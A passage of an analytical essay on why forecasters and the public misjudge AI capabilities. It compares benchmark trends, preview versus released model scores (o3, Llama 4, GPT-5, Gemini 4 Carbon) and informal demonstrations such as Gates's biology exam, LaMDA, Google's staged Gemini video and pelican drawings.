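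Most of the panel's forecasts about everyday use are for dates that have not yet arrived. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median superforecaster expected 2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster says AI is like a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to deal with regulations city by city.

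AI researchers seem to expect a similar delay. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues warn that very few forecasts of this kind can be checked yet, so nobody can say how reliable the forecasters are.

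### One jump or a faster trend

Measured trends can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. By the time AISI published the February estimate in May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

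An exponential trend has the form

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H* is the task length, *t* the time in months and *d* the doubling time. A single jump raises *H*₀ and leaves *d* unchanged, so later models stay above the old trend by the same factor. A faster trend has a smaller *d*, so later models pull further and further away from the old one. Suppose the old trend predicts one hour and a new model manages four:

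| Months after the surprising model | Old trend (*d* = 4.7) | Single jump (*d* = 4.7) | Faster trend (*d* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4.7 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| 9.4 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 35 hours |

When a surprising result first comes in, both explanations fit it. Only results from later models can show which is right, and only if the test has long enough tasks. The next models might also fall back to the old trend, which would mean the surprising model just came early.

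AISI's test was poorly suited to telling these apart. Its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could not show the model's limit. AISI had also timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

Other evidence helps a little in judging whether the pace of progress changed. Leaving out any one of the earlier models kept the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the old trend did not depend on a single result. Models from two companies exceeded that trend, so a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation. But both results arrived within about three months, which is too short a period to measure a new doubling time. On METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2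 months to 4, but one new point has little effect on a line fitted to many older ones, even if the pace has really changed.

Release dates add another complication, because a chart with one point per model name wouldn't show improvements between versions of the same model. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one simulated attack, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

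Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the chance of a doubling time below four months at about 53%. The market closes at the end of 2026.

### Judging AI by old models

Someone who knows the growth rate exactly will still forecast too low if they start from an old result. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, a forecaster who starts from a model one year out of date will underestimate the time horizon by a factor of about seven. This happened on a smaller scale in the AI Digest survey, where some people based their forecasts on a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had already announced 71.7% for its model o3.

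Academic research can mislead readers in the same way, because a study takes months to publish and companies keep releasing models in the meantime. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far behind such studies are. The audit, first released in May and revised in September, began with 112,303 publications from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords about language models. Of these, 18,574 tested a model on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. The audit used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the tested models with the best model publicly available at the time of testing.

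They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the next generation. The gap in the papers grew by about 4 points a year. It measures only how outdated the models were on the day of the test, so they were even further behind by the time anyone read the paper.

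The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers checked stated when the testing took place, and they had to estimate the date for the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because the estimated dates are too late, which would exaggerate the gap, or because researchers who record their dates also choose newer models. The smaller figure is safer to rely on, and even by that measure the typical study tested a model behind the frontier.

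In addition to the problem of old models, some researchers test a company's cheaper model when a stronger one is available, and many do not report the settings they used. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices might combine. If nine aspects of a test each independently reduced performance by 10%, measured performance would be only 0.9^9, or about 39%, of what the model could achieve. Real effects overlap, so this is not an estimate for any actual study.

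Readers of the abstracts often cannot see any of this. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which GPT-4o mini, without reasoning or web search, does badly at diagnosing patients. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper repeats it, and a doctor reasonably concludes that no current model can diagnose patients. The researchers did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would change, and they did not ask forecasters what they had read. But an expert who learned about AI mainly from such papers would have started from too low a baseline.

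## What was announced before release and what was measured afterwards

Developers' announcements are more up to date than academic studies, and often describe a model months before its release. They can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating the released model's abilities, because the announced version may be stronger. The best-documented example is OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025.

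### The two versions of o3

One of the tests OpenAI chose to present was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid changing into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave scores of 76% and 88% for a preview of o3. ARC Prize is the non-profit that runs the test. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave much lower scores for the released model:

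| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 sampled answers per task | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 sampled answers per task | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |

Each score comes from 100 tasks that ARC Prize does not publish. Even the smallest gap between the two versions, nearly 23 points, is too large to be due to chance.

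OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview. It had tuned the released model for chat and other products and added image input. It also indicated that customers would get less inference compute than the preview had used. The preview's cheaper run used about 335,000 tokens per task, and the expensive one used 57 million. At the prices OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, those runs would cost $26 and $4,560 per task, compared with the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

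In the two preview runs, using 172 times as much compute raised the score by 12 points. At that rate, the score would fall from 76% to 53% if the model used about 20,000 times less compute than in the lower-compute run. That is about 17 tokens per task, too few to write out most answers. This estimate is crude, because extra compute probably helps more at small budgets than at large ones, but it suggests that the change of model mattered too.

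Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped the preview. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training tasks. The released model had no direct training on ARC-AGI, though it had probably seen some of the public tasks. The training tasks exist for this purpose and are separate from the test tasks, so training on them is not contamination in the usual sense. But ARC Prize could not test a version of the preview without this training, so outsiders cannot tell how many points the training added.

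The released model also had a "high" setting, at which it often timed out. ARC Prize got answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be easier. The model solved about 30 of the 100 tasks, so its true score was at least 30%. ARC Prize treats 82% as an upper bound.

A second result from December caused as much excitement. In OpenAI's livestream, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that existing products scored below 2% on the FrontierMath benchmark and that o3 scored above 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. In April, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, found that the released model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Gülen (2025) adds that OpenAI's published results had included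 a lower score that matched Epoch's. Anyone who relied on that lower score in December would have known roughly what to expect from the released model.

The question set had changed in the meantime. According to gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), Epoch tested the model on 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an older set of 180. This cannot explain the whole difference if the new set included all the old problems. A model that solved 25% of the 180 old problems and failed every new one would still solve 45 of the 290, or 15.5%. A better scaffold and more inference compute, which Epoch also suggested as explanations, probably account for much of the rest, along with the change of model.

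Similarly, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool, but Epoch got only 11% with its own scaffold. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, explained that OpenAI had given the model far more reasoning time than users could get, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by an employee of the European AI Office.

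### Who owned the mathematics problems

In December 2024, people reading about o3's scores had no guarantee that developers hadn't seen the test questions, at least for FrontierMath. Some still found the scores especially trustworthy because they thought no developer could have seen the questions. A thread quoted in *o3 oh my* describes ARC and FrontierMath as "strongly guaranteed to be uncontaminated".

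Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would get only the questions. Under their contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that an AI company was paying for the problems, although the contract had allowed Epoch to tell them.

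None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and extra compute is enough to explain why a preview would score higher than a product. But a developer that has the answers can also use a benchmark to choose training methods, which may raise the score without any memorisation. People who believed that nobody at OpenAI had seen the problems therefore gave the 25% score too much weight.

### What enthusiasts and sceptics got wrong

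François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called the o3 preview "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change. He also thought o3 was not yet artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He expected o3 to score under 30% on a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, even with a large compute budget. The released model later scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low and medium settings.

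Experts were less careful about FrontierMath. Glazer was shocked by o3's 25% score and expected the model to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The essay's author, a former Olympiad silver medallist, was also alarmed, but then tried o3-mini and could not get it to solve any recent Olympiad problem. o3-mini did about as well as Hungary's best student would in eighth grade.

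The essay attributes this to the format of the problems. A FrontierMath answer is a number or another object that a computer can check, whereas Olympiad problems require a proof. A model can sometimes find the right number by calculation or a lucky guess without having a proof. Despite expertise in mathematics and in the benchmark itself, Glazer made a mistake similar to that of the volunteers in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments. A person who could solve a quarter of FrontierMath would find most high-school problems easy, but the same inference fails for a model.

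However, although Glazer was wrong about one model, he was off by only a few months about AI in general. Models reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, and the best score on FrontierMath was well above 25% by the end of that year. It took a year for a product to pass the preview's higher score on ARC-AGI-1. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than the preview in December 2025 and cost about $12 per task, compared with roughly $4,500 for the preview.

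The product released in April 2025 lacked the preview's abilities, but it was a mistake to dismiss the preview's scores as hype, because products had those abilities within another eight months. The preview was a better guide to products a year later than to the next one. Chollet had predicted that the cost would fall dramatically over the following months and years, and had advised people to plan for it.

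### Llama 4 and the scores that held up

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta's download page compared the model's price and Chatbot Arena rating with those of its rivals. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who had formerly worked at Meta, called the results "fake". VentureBeat reported that he had noticed that the rating belonged to a different version, "optimized for conversationality", which Meta had not released.

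Meta had tried many variants on the site, so luck may have helped this one, but it also had a different style. Lambert found it juvenile and full of emojis, which voters evidently liked. Nobody could download this variant, so developers who wanted to write software with Llama 4 could learn little from its rating.

The reaction also led some people to underrate the released model. Lambert thought it was quite smart and had a reasonable tone. In an independent user's test, it scored 16% on 225 coding tasks, well below older models of similar size. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed such uneven results on faults in how other companies were running the model, and expected the fixes to take several days. If he was right, some of the low scores understated the model's ability. An unverified post also accused Meta of mixing test questions into the training data, which Al-Dahle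 denied.

After two cases like these, one might suspect that developers' scores are usually inflated. Epoch AI checked this by running GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers. Seven of the developers had reported their own scores:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
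| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

The eighth developer, Mistral, had endorsed another tester's score, which was 2.7 points lower than Epoch's. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

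Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a developer could have added 4 to 6 points to its score without failing the test. Six of the seven developers' scores were higher than Epoch's, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time if errors in either direction were equally likely. But the average difference was only 1.1 points. Even if all of it were deliberate, it would be far smaller than the gap of at least 23 points between the two versions of o3.

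The largest difference in the table, for Llama 4 Maverick, is still small. Meta reported a fair score for the released model on a standard test, but a misleading one for a special version in a ranking based on users' votes. GPQA leaves a developer less room to raise the score through elicitation than FrontierMath does, because its questions are multiple-choice and need no elaborate scaffold. These eight results are therefore weak evidence about scores for agents, which depend much more on the software around the model.

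### Are release documents advertising?

Lambert described Llama 4's Arena result as part of a "major marketing push". Many critics regard release documents as advertising, and they have good reason to. ARC Prize tested the o3 preview at two compute levels that OpenAI had specified, and presented the scores alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at an OpenAI product event. A company also chooses which benchmarks to include in the announcement, which rivals to show in the chart and which score to headline.

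The GPQA results suggest that the standard scores companies report for released models, though they serve as advertising, are usually correct to within a few points. One likely reason is that anyone can buy access and repeat the test, so a false score would soon embarrass the company. Nobody could buy access to the o3 preview. OpenAI did invite ARC Prize to test it, and Chen mentioned the compute settings while announcing the FrontierMath score, but outsiders could not find out how the model would do with less compute.

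Long technical reports also contain things an advertisement would leave out. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, for example, lists embarrassing mistakes the model made. Admitting some faults may make the rest of the document more convincing, but readers can check the admissions against their own experience once the model is out.

Vague comparisons with people deserve more suspicion. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as the first model at or above expert level on well-specified professional tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The claim was based on a score of 70.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of office work in 44 professions. The score may be correct, but "expert level" depends on which tasks count as well specified, and OpenAI, which sells the model, decided that.

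### GPT-5 and the supposed wall

GPT-5's score on GPQA was accurate to within about a point, yet many people misjudged the model. In July 2025, Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he could not, which had made him feel useless. At the launch in August, he compared the model to a PhD-level expert in any subject. The name raised expectations further, because people remembered how much better GPT-4 had been than GPT-3.

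GPT-5's launch went badly. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz lists usage limits, missing features, the removal of older models that users liked, and a fault in the router, the software that chooses which version of GPT-5 answers a request. The name "GPT-5" covered at least three models, from a fast one to an expensive one that reasons at length, and many people who thought they were judging OpenAI's best model had used the fast one. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

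Independent measurements showed ordinary progress. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon on software tasks at 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. The horizon would have been 2 hours and 10 minutes on METR's long-run trend, in which it doubles about every seven months. METR's 95% interval ran from about one hour to nearly four and a half, so this estimate alone could not rule out a slowdown or a leap. But AISI later found faster growth in METR's data, which shows that progress had not stalled.

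The size of the improvement depended on which earlier model was used for comparison. Suppose a company improves its model by 20 points over two years. If it releases nothing in between, customers see a large improvement, but if it releases four models that each gain 5 points, the last looks like a minor update. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 since GPT-4. Mowshowitz argues that critics measured the change from o3 and treated it as all the progress since GPT-4. Dean Ball, whom he quotes, thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

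Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model instead of GPT-5 but lacked the chips to serve it to everyone who would want it, so the company aimed for a model that was cheap to run. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, found GPT-5's performance middling across tasks but praised its speed and low cost. Because GPT-5 was built to be cheap, it is poor evidence of what OpenAI could do with a larger budget.

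Mowshowitz worried most about the reaction in Washington. He quotes Dave Kasten's report that many people in policy circles who barely used AI were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The Financial Times cited analysts who thought officials no longer regarded AGI as a risk and had turned to selling American chips and models abroad. If officials drew this conclusion from GPT-5, they made a serious mistake, because a disappointing product is weak evidence about the pace of research.

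The evidence that GPT-5 changed anyone's policy is weak, though, and comes mainly from one person's conversations and a newspaper's unnamed analysts. Mowshowitz concedes that the administration had chosen its course months before and that GPT-5 only gave it a new talking point. Disappointment may have made existing views harder to change, a smaller effect that could still matter.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that China had caught up, and share prices fell. Mowshowitz considers R1 a good but ordinary model, well behind the best. He attributes the panic to a misleading $6 million cost figure, an attractive free app and the novelty of watching the model reason. The GPQA score DeepSeek reported for R1 was almost identical to the one Epoch measured. Accurate scores did not stop people from overrating R1 or underrating GPT-5, because price,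 presentation and expectations influenced them more.

AI models kept improving after GPT-5, contrary to claims that progress had stopped. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval four months after GPT-5 came out, nearly double GPT-5's 38.8%. Some users remained unimpressed by GPT-5 for practical reasons, such as the errors it introduced into large software projects, and they could be right about those errors despite the later progress.

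### A private leader and an unfinished rival

By late 2026, outside testers were ranking models that most people could not yet use. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 59, while Google was still limiting access to selected users. Carbon led on four of the index's nine tests. It came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a separate index of coding agents, 59 to 62, and several models beat it on a test of long office tasks. The "#1" ranking was correct as an average, but a programmer could reasonably have preferred Opus 5.5.

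Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of its index the day before. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) had reported scores from an earlier version: 61 for Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, and 63 for Claude Opus 5. Anyone who compared these scores directly with Carbon's 59 would have concluded that Google's new leader was worse than rivals' models from the summer.

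*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 10 November, less than two weeks after the ranking. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) already described the model's benchmark results as "then-industry leading". A separate cybersecurity version with fewer safeguards remained restricted to selected defenders.

Carbon's results held up after the release. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) listed it at 60 on 18 November. Its coding score had fallen from 59 to 55, but Opus 5.5's had also fallen, from 62 to 58, which suggests that the test had changed rather than either model. However, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon had all overtaken Carbon within three weeks of it reaching first place.

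Early testing by an independent firm worked much better for Carbon than for o3. Carbon was already close to release, and Artificial Analysis tested it at a setting that Google later sold. The longer the wait between testing and release, the more time a model has to change, sometimes for the better, as happened with a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview.

Sometimes the only information available before a model's release is an opinion. On 10 November, Musk wrote that his unreleased Grok 4.8 would be "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He also said that the next major model, Grok 5, could overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within months.

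People seldom criticise their own products, so such an admission is more credible than praise. But Musk may have wanted to lower expectations for Grok 4.8 or direct attention to Grok 5. The model was also unfinished. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he said on the same day that Grok 4.8 had moved from its initial training to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This stage can improve a model a great deal, so Musk's comparison was partly a forecast, although he had far better information than any outsider.

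Musk's earlier forecasts had a mixed record. In September 2025, he said that winning had never been a possible outcome for his competitor Anthropic. In July 2026, after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he wrote that he had been "clearly wrong" and that Anthropic was the leader in AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026).

Musk was too optimistic about dates for his own models. On 14 September 2026, he said that Grok 4.8 would finish its initial training and start reinforcement learning that week, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Eight weeks later, he described it as having just reached that stage and blamed part of the delay on a rewrite of the training software.

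Musk was more modest about abilities. He judged Grok 4.7 about as good as Claude Opus 5.0 but no better, and thought Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). His estimate for Grok 4.7 is plausible, since Grok 4.6 was only 2 points behind Opus 5.0 on Artificial Analysis's index a month earlier.

Nobody can check the remark about Grok 4.8 yet. In late November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) described the model as reportedly in beta testing, with no public benchmark results or release date. On 6 December, Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, also found no official date or scores, only a rumour that the model would come out on 9 December, based on a teaser image with a pale "9" in one corner.

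## Informal demonstrations: private trials, staged videos and viral prompts

Many people formed their first strong opinion of a new model by watching it do one thing or by trying a favourite question on it. Such demonstrations have impressed powerful people and reached millions of viewers. Enough time has passed since the best-known cases to compare what people concluded with what the models could do.

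### Bill Gates's biology exam

In mid-2022 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take to earn college credit, by answering questions it had not specifically trained on. Gates expected this to take two or three years, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*, but OpenAI was ready in September. Gates watched an early version of GPT-4 get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and write what he considered outstanding answers to the open-ended questions, as he recalls in an essay reprinted in SHRM's *The Age of AI has Begun*. *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he came to regard AI as one of only two revolutionary technologies he had seen demonstrated, along with the graphical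 user interface, the windows and icons that replaced typed commands.

This trial was closer to a proper test than most demonstrations are. Gates chose the exam, said beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, and knew how many questions the model got wrong. OpenAI chose when to invite him, so he would not have seen any earlier failures, but a score of 59 out of 60 is still impressive if the questions were new to the model.

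OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, confirmed the result, listing a 5 in biology, the top grade. The older GPT-3.5 scored a 4, which is also a comfortable pass. Gates had picked biology because he thought the exam required critical thinking and not just recall, but it was evidently easier for language models than he assumed. His broader conclusion that AI was about to become enormously important still looks right in 2026, although the exam alone was weaker evidence for it than he believed.

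### Unicorns and eggs

Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, spent much longer with an early version of GPT-4. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) describes their experiments and concludes that the model could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Microsoft researchers argued that GPT-4 might have seen any existing benchmark during training, so they invented unusual tasks. The most famous was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in text. The version they had could not process images, but it produced a crude, recognisable unicorn. They then altered the code, removed the horn and asked the model to put it back, which it did in the right place. A model that had only memorised a drawing would probably have failed.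 In another task, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and resting the laptop on top.

Critics objected that outsiders could not repeat these experiments. OpenAI had given the released GPT-4 further safety training, and Bubeck later said in a talk that its unicorns got worse as this training went on. An outsider who got a poor unicorn from the public model could not tell whether the cause was the different version or a lucky drawing in the paper. The researchers had also chosen which examples to print, usually without saying how many attempts they had made. They acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that companies were using the format of a research paper for public relations.

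These objections are fair, but the paper also reported failures and gave figures for some of them. GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time on single-digit sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. When the researchers told it to write out the intermediate steps, it made no mistakes even with numbers up to 40. This result turned out to be a good guide to later progress, because reasoning models improved a great deal by working through problems at length before answering.

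The paper's general claim has held up better than its critics might have expected. GPT-4 was much more versatile than earlier models, as the public could confirm by using it. Whether it showed "sparks" of AGI depends mostly on how AGI is defined, and no later measurement can settle that. The researchers were too cautious when they suspected that models might need a new design that went beyond predicting the next word in order to plan well. Companies have since achieved far more with descendants of the same design than the paper's examples of bad planning suggested.

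### Nine conversations with LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, drew a much bolder conclusion from a private trial of LaMDA, an unreleased conversational system. Google had asked him to look for bias in it, but by June 2022 he believed it was sentient, and he published an interview with it as evidence. Google put him on leave (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). The company said that he had broken its confidentiality rules and that there was no evidence for his claim (Rev, *Google engineer says chatbot AI is a sentient being Transcript*).

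The interview combines four sessions from 28 March 2022 and five from the next day, as TweakTown pointed out, though it reads like one long conversation. Lemoine (2022) explains in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a collaborator joined the sessions and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's replies. This was more honest than some news coverage implied, because the document marks the edited prompts. The editing is still a problem because a model's reply depends on the exact prompt, and readers cannot see the original wording.

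The larger weakness was in the questions. Lemoine told LaMDA early on that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, explains that LaMDA generated several possible replies each time and used the one that scored highest. Google had trained the scoring partly on people's judgments of whether a reply was sensible and interesting. A moving speech about inner life would do well by those criteria after a prompt about sentience, whether or not the system felt anything.

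A simple check would have been to rephrase or repeat the question. Robert J. Marks, who interviewed Lemoine for a podcast, had done this with GPT-3. It first answered that it was sentient and then that it was not, according to Mind Matters' *Transcript Episode 280 Blake Lemoine Bingecast* (2024). Lemoine replied that GPT-3 was only a language model, whereas LaMDA had many other components. That difference may be relevant, but the interview contained no test of whether those components made LaMDA's statements about itself more trustworthy.

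Lemoine's conclusion looks no better in 2026, because later chatbots have shown how easily a system can produce fluent claims about feelings. A transcript of such claims is therefore very poor evidence that LaMDA had feelings or that it lacked them. ZDNet's *Sentient?* found that LaMDA came across as a typical chatbot, and quoted critics who had already warned that people would find such systems seductive.

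An engineer who tested AI for a living had found an unreleased system so fluent that he took it for a person. His reaction was weak evidence about whether the system had feelings, but it was a fairly good sign that products capable of convincing conversation were close. People who dismissed the whole affair missed that sign. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later.

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023, Google released a video of its new model, Gemini, showing an interaction that had never taken place in the form shown. In the video, a person draws a duck, moves cups around and makes hand gestures while Gemini appears to watch and comment aloud in real time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recommended the video as the best way to understand what Gemini could do, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

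Google admitted in the video's description that it had reduced delays and shortened Gemini's answers. According to Pixel Envy's *Google’s Tricky Gemini Demo*, a spokesperson then told Parmy Olson of Bloomberg that the company had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage. The voice in the video was reading those prompts aloud. Assembly's *Google faces backlash for fabricating AI interactivity* adds that the makers had edited together successful responses.

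A Google blog post about the video gave some of the real prompts. For the rock, paper, scissors scene, Gemini received three pictures together, a question about what the person was doing and a hint that it was a game. In the video, it seems to recognise the game from the moving hands alone.

Sissie Hsiao, a vice-president at Google, defended the video as "completely real" apart from the shortening (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The answers were real, since Gemini had produced them, but the video selected the successes and also altered the task. Altering the task was worse, because a selected success at least shows that the model can sometimes do the task, while a correct answer about three still pictures, given a hint, is almost no evidence that a model can follow live video without hints.

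In 2025 Google began letting people talk with Gemini about what their phone's camera was showing, so the video was a reasonable picture of a later product. But anyone who believed it in 2023 credited Gemini with these abilities more than a year too early. The o3 preview had achieved its high scores, though at great expense, whereas no version of Gemini in 2023, however expensive to run, could do what the video showed.

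### A pelican on a bicycle

Once a model is public, anyone can make their own demonstration. Since October 2024, Simon Willison has asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image file made of written instructions for shapes and colours. Willison explains that pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, and a reader can see at a glance whether the wheels connect to the frame. People often give more weight to impressions like this than they admit. By his account, the model considered best changed five times in November 2025, and the judgment depended mostly on "vibes".

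Willison meant the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. To his surprise, for about a year and a half the models that drew better pelicans were generally more useful too. Then, in April 2026, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. Willison also tried a flamingo on a unicycle, a prompt he had kept secret in case companies were training for the pelican, and Qwen won again (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*). He very much doubted that Qwen was the more powerful or useful model, and concluded that even the loose connection between pelicans and usefulness no longer held.

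When a prompt becomes famous, companies have a reason to train their models on it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company would get caught, because he would ask any model that drew the pelican suspiciously well for other animals on other vehicles. Dylan Castillo, a software developer, later did this systematically, combining eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts and running each one three times on seven models. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was not among the seven, rated the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together.

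Castillo (2026) reports in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that pelicans on bicycles came 42nd of the 48 combinations. They may be hard to draw, so he also estimated how much better each company's model did on pelicans, on bicycles and on the two together than the difficulty of the drawing and the model's general level would predict. Only one of these 21 estimates was statistically significant, a small advantage for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles. If no company had trained for the test and the estimates were independent, there would be a 66% chance (1 − 0.95^21) of at least one such result.

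The study's results make crude cheating unlikely, but its margins of error were about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, so it could have missed a small boost. It also could not detect whether a company had trained its model to draw SVGs in general. Such training would be legitimate, since people want illustrations, but it would make the pelican a worse guide to the model's other abilities. Willison (2026) praised the study as far more diligent than his own spot checks and called his benchmark "deeply unscientific".

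### The wrong Flash

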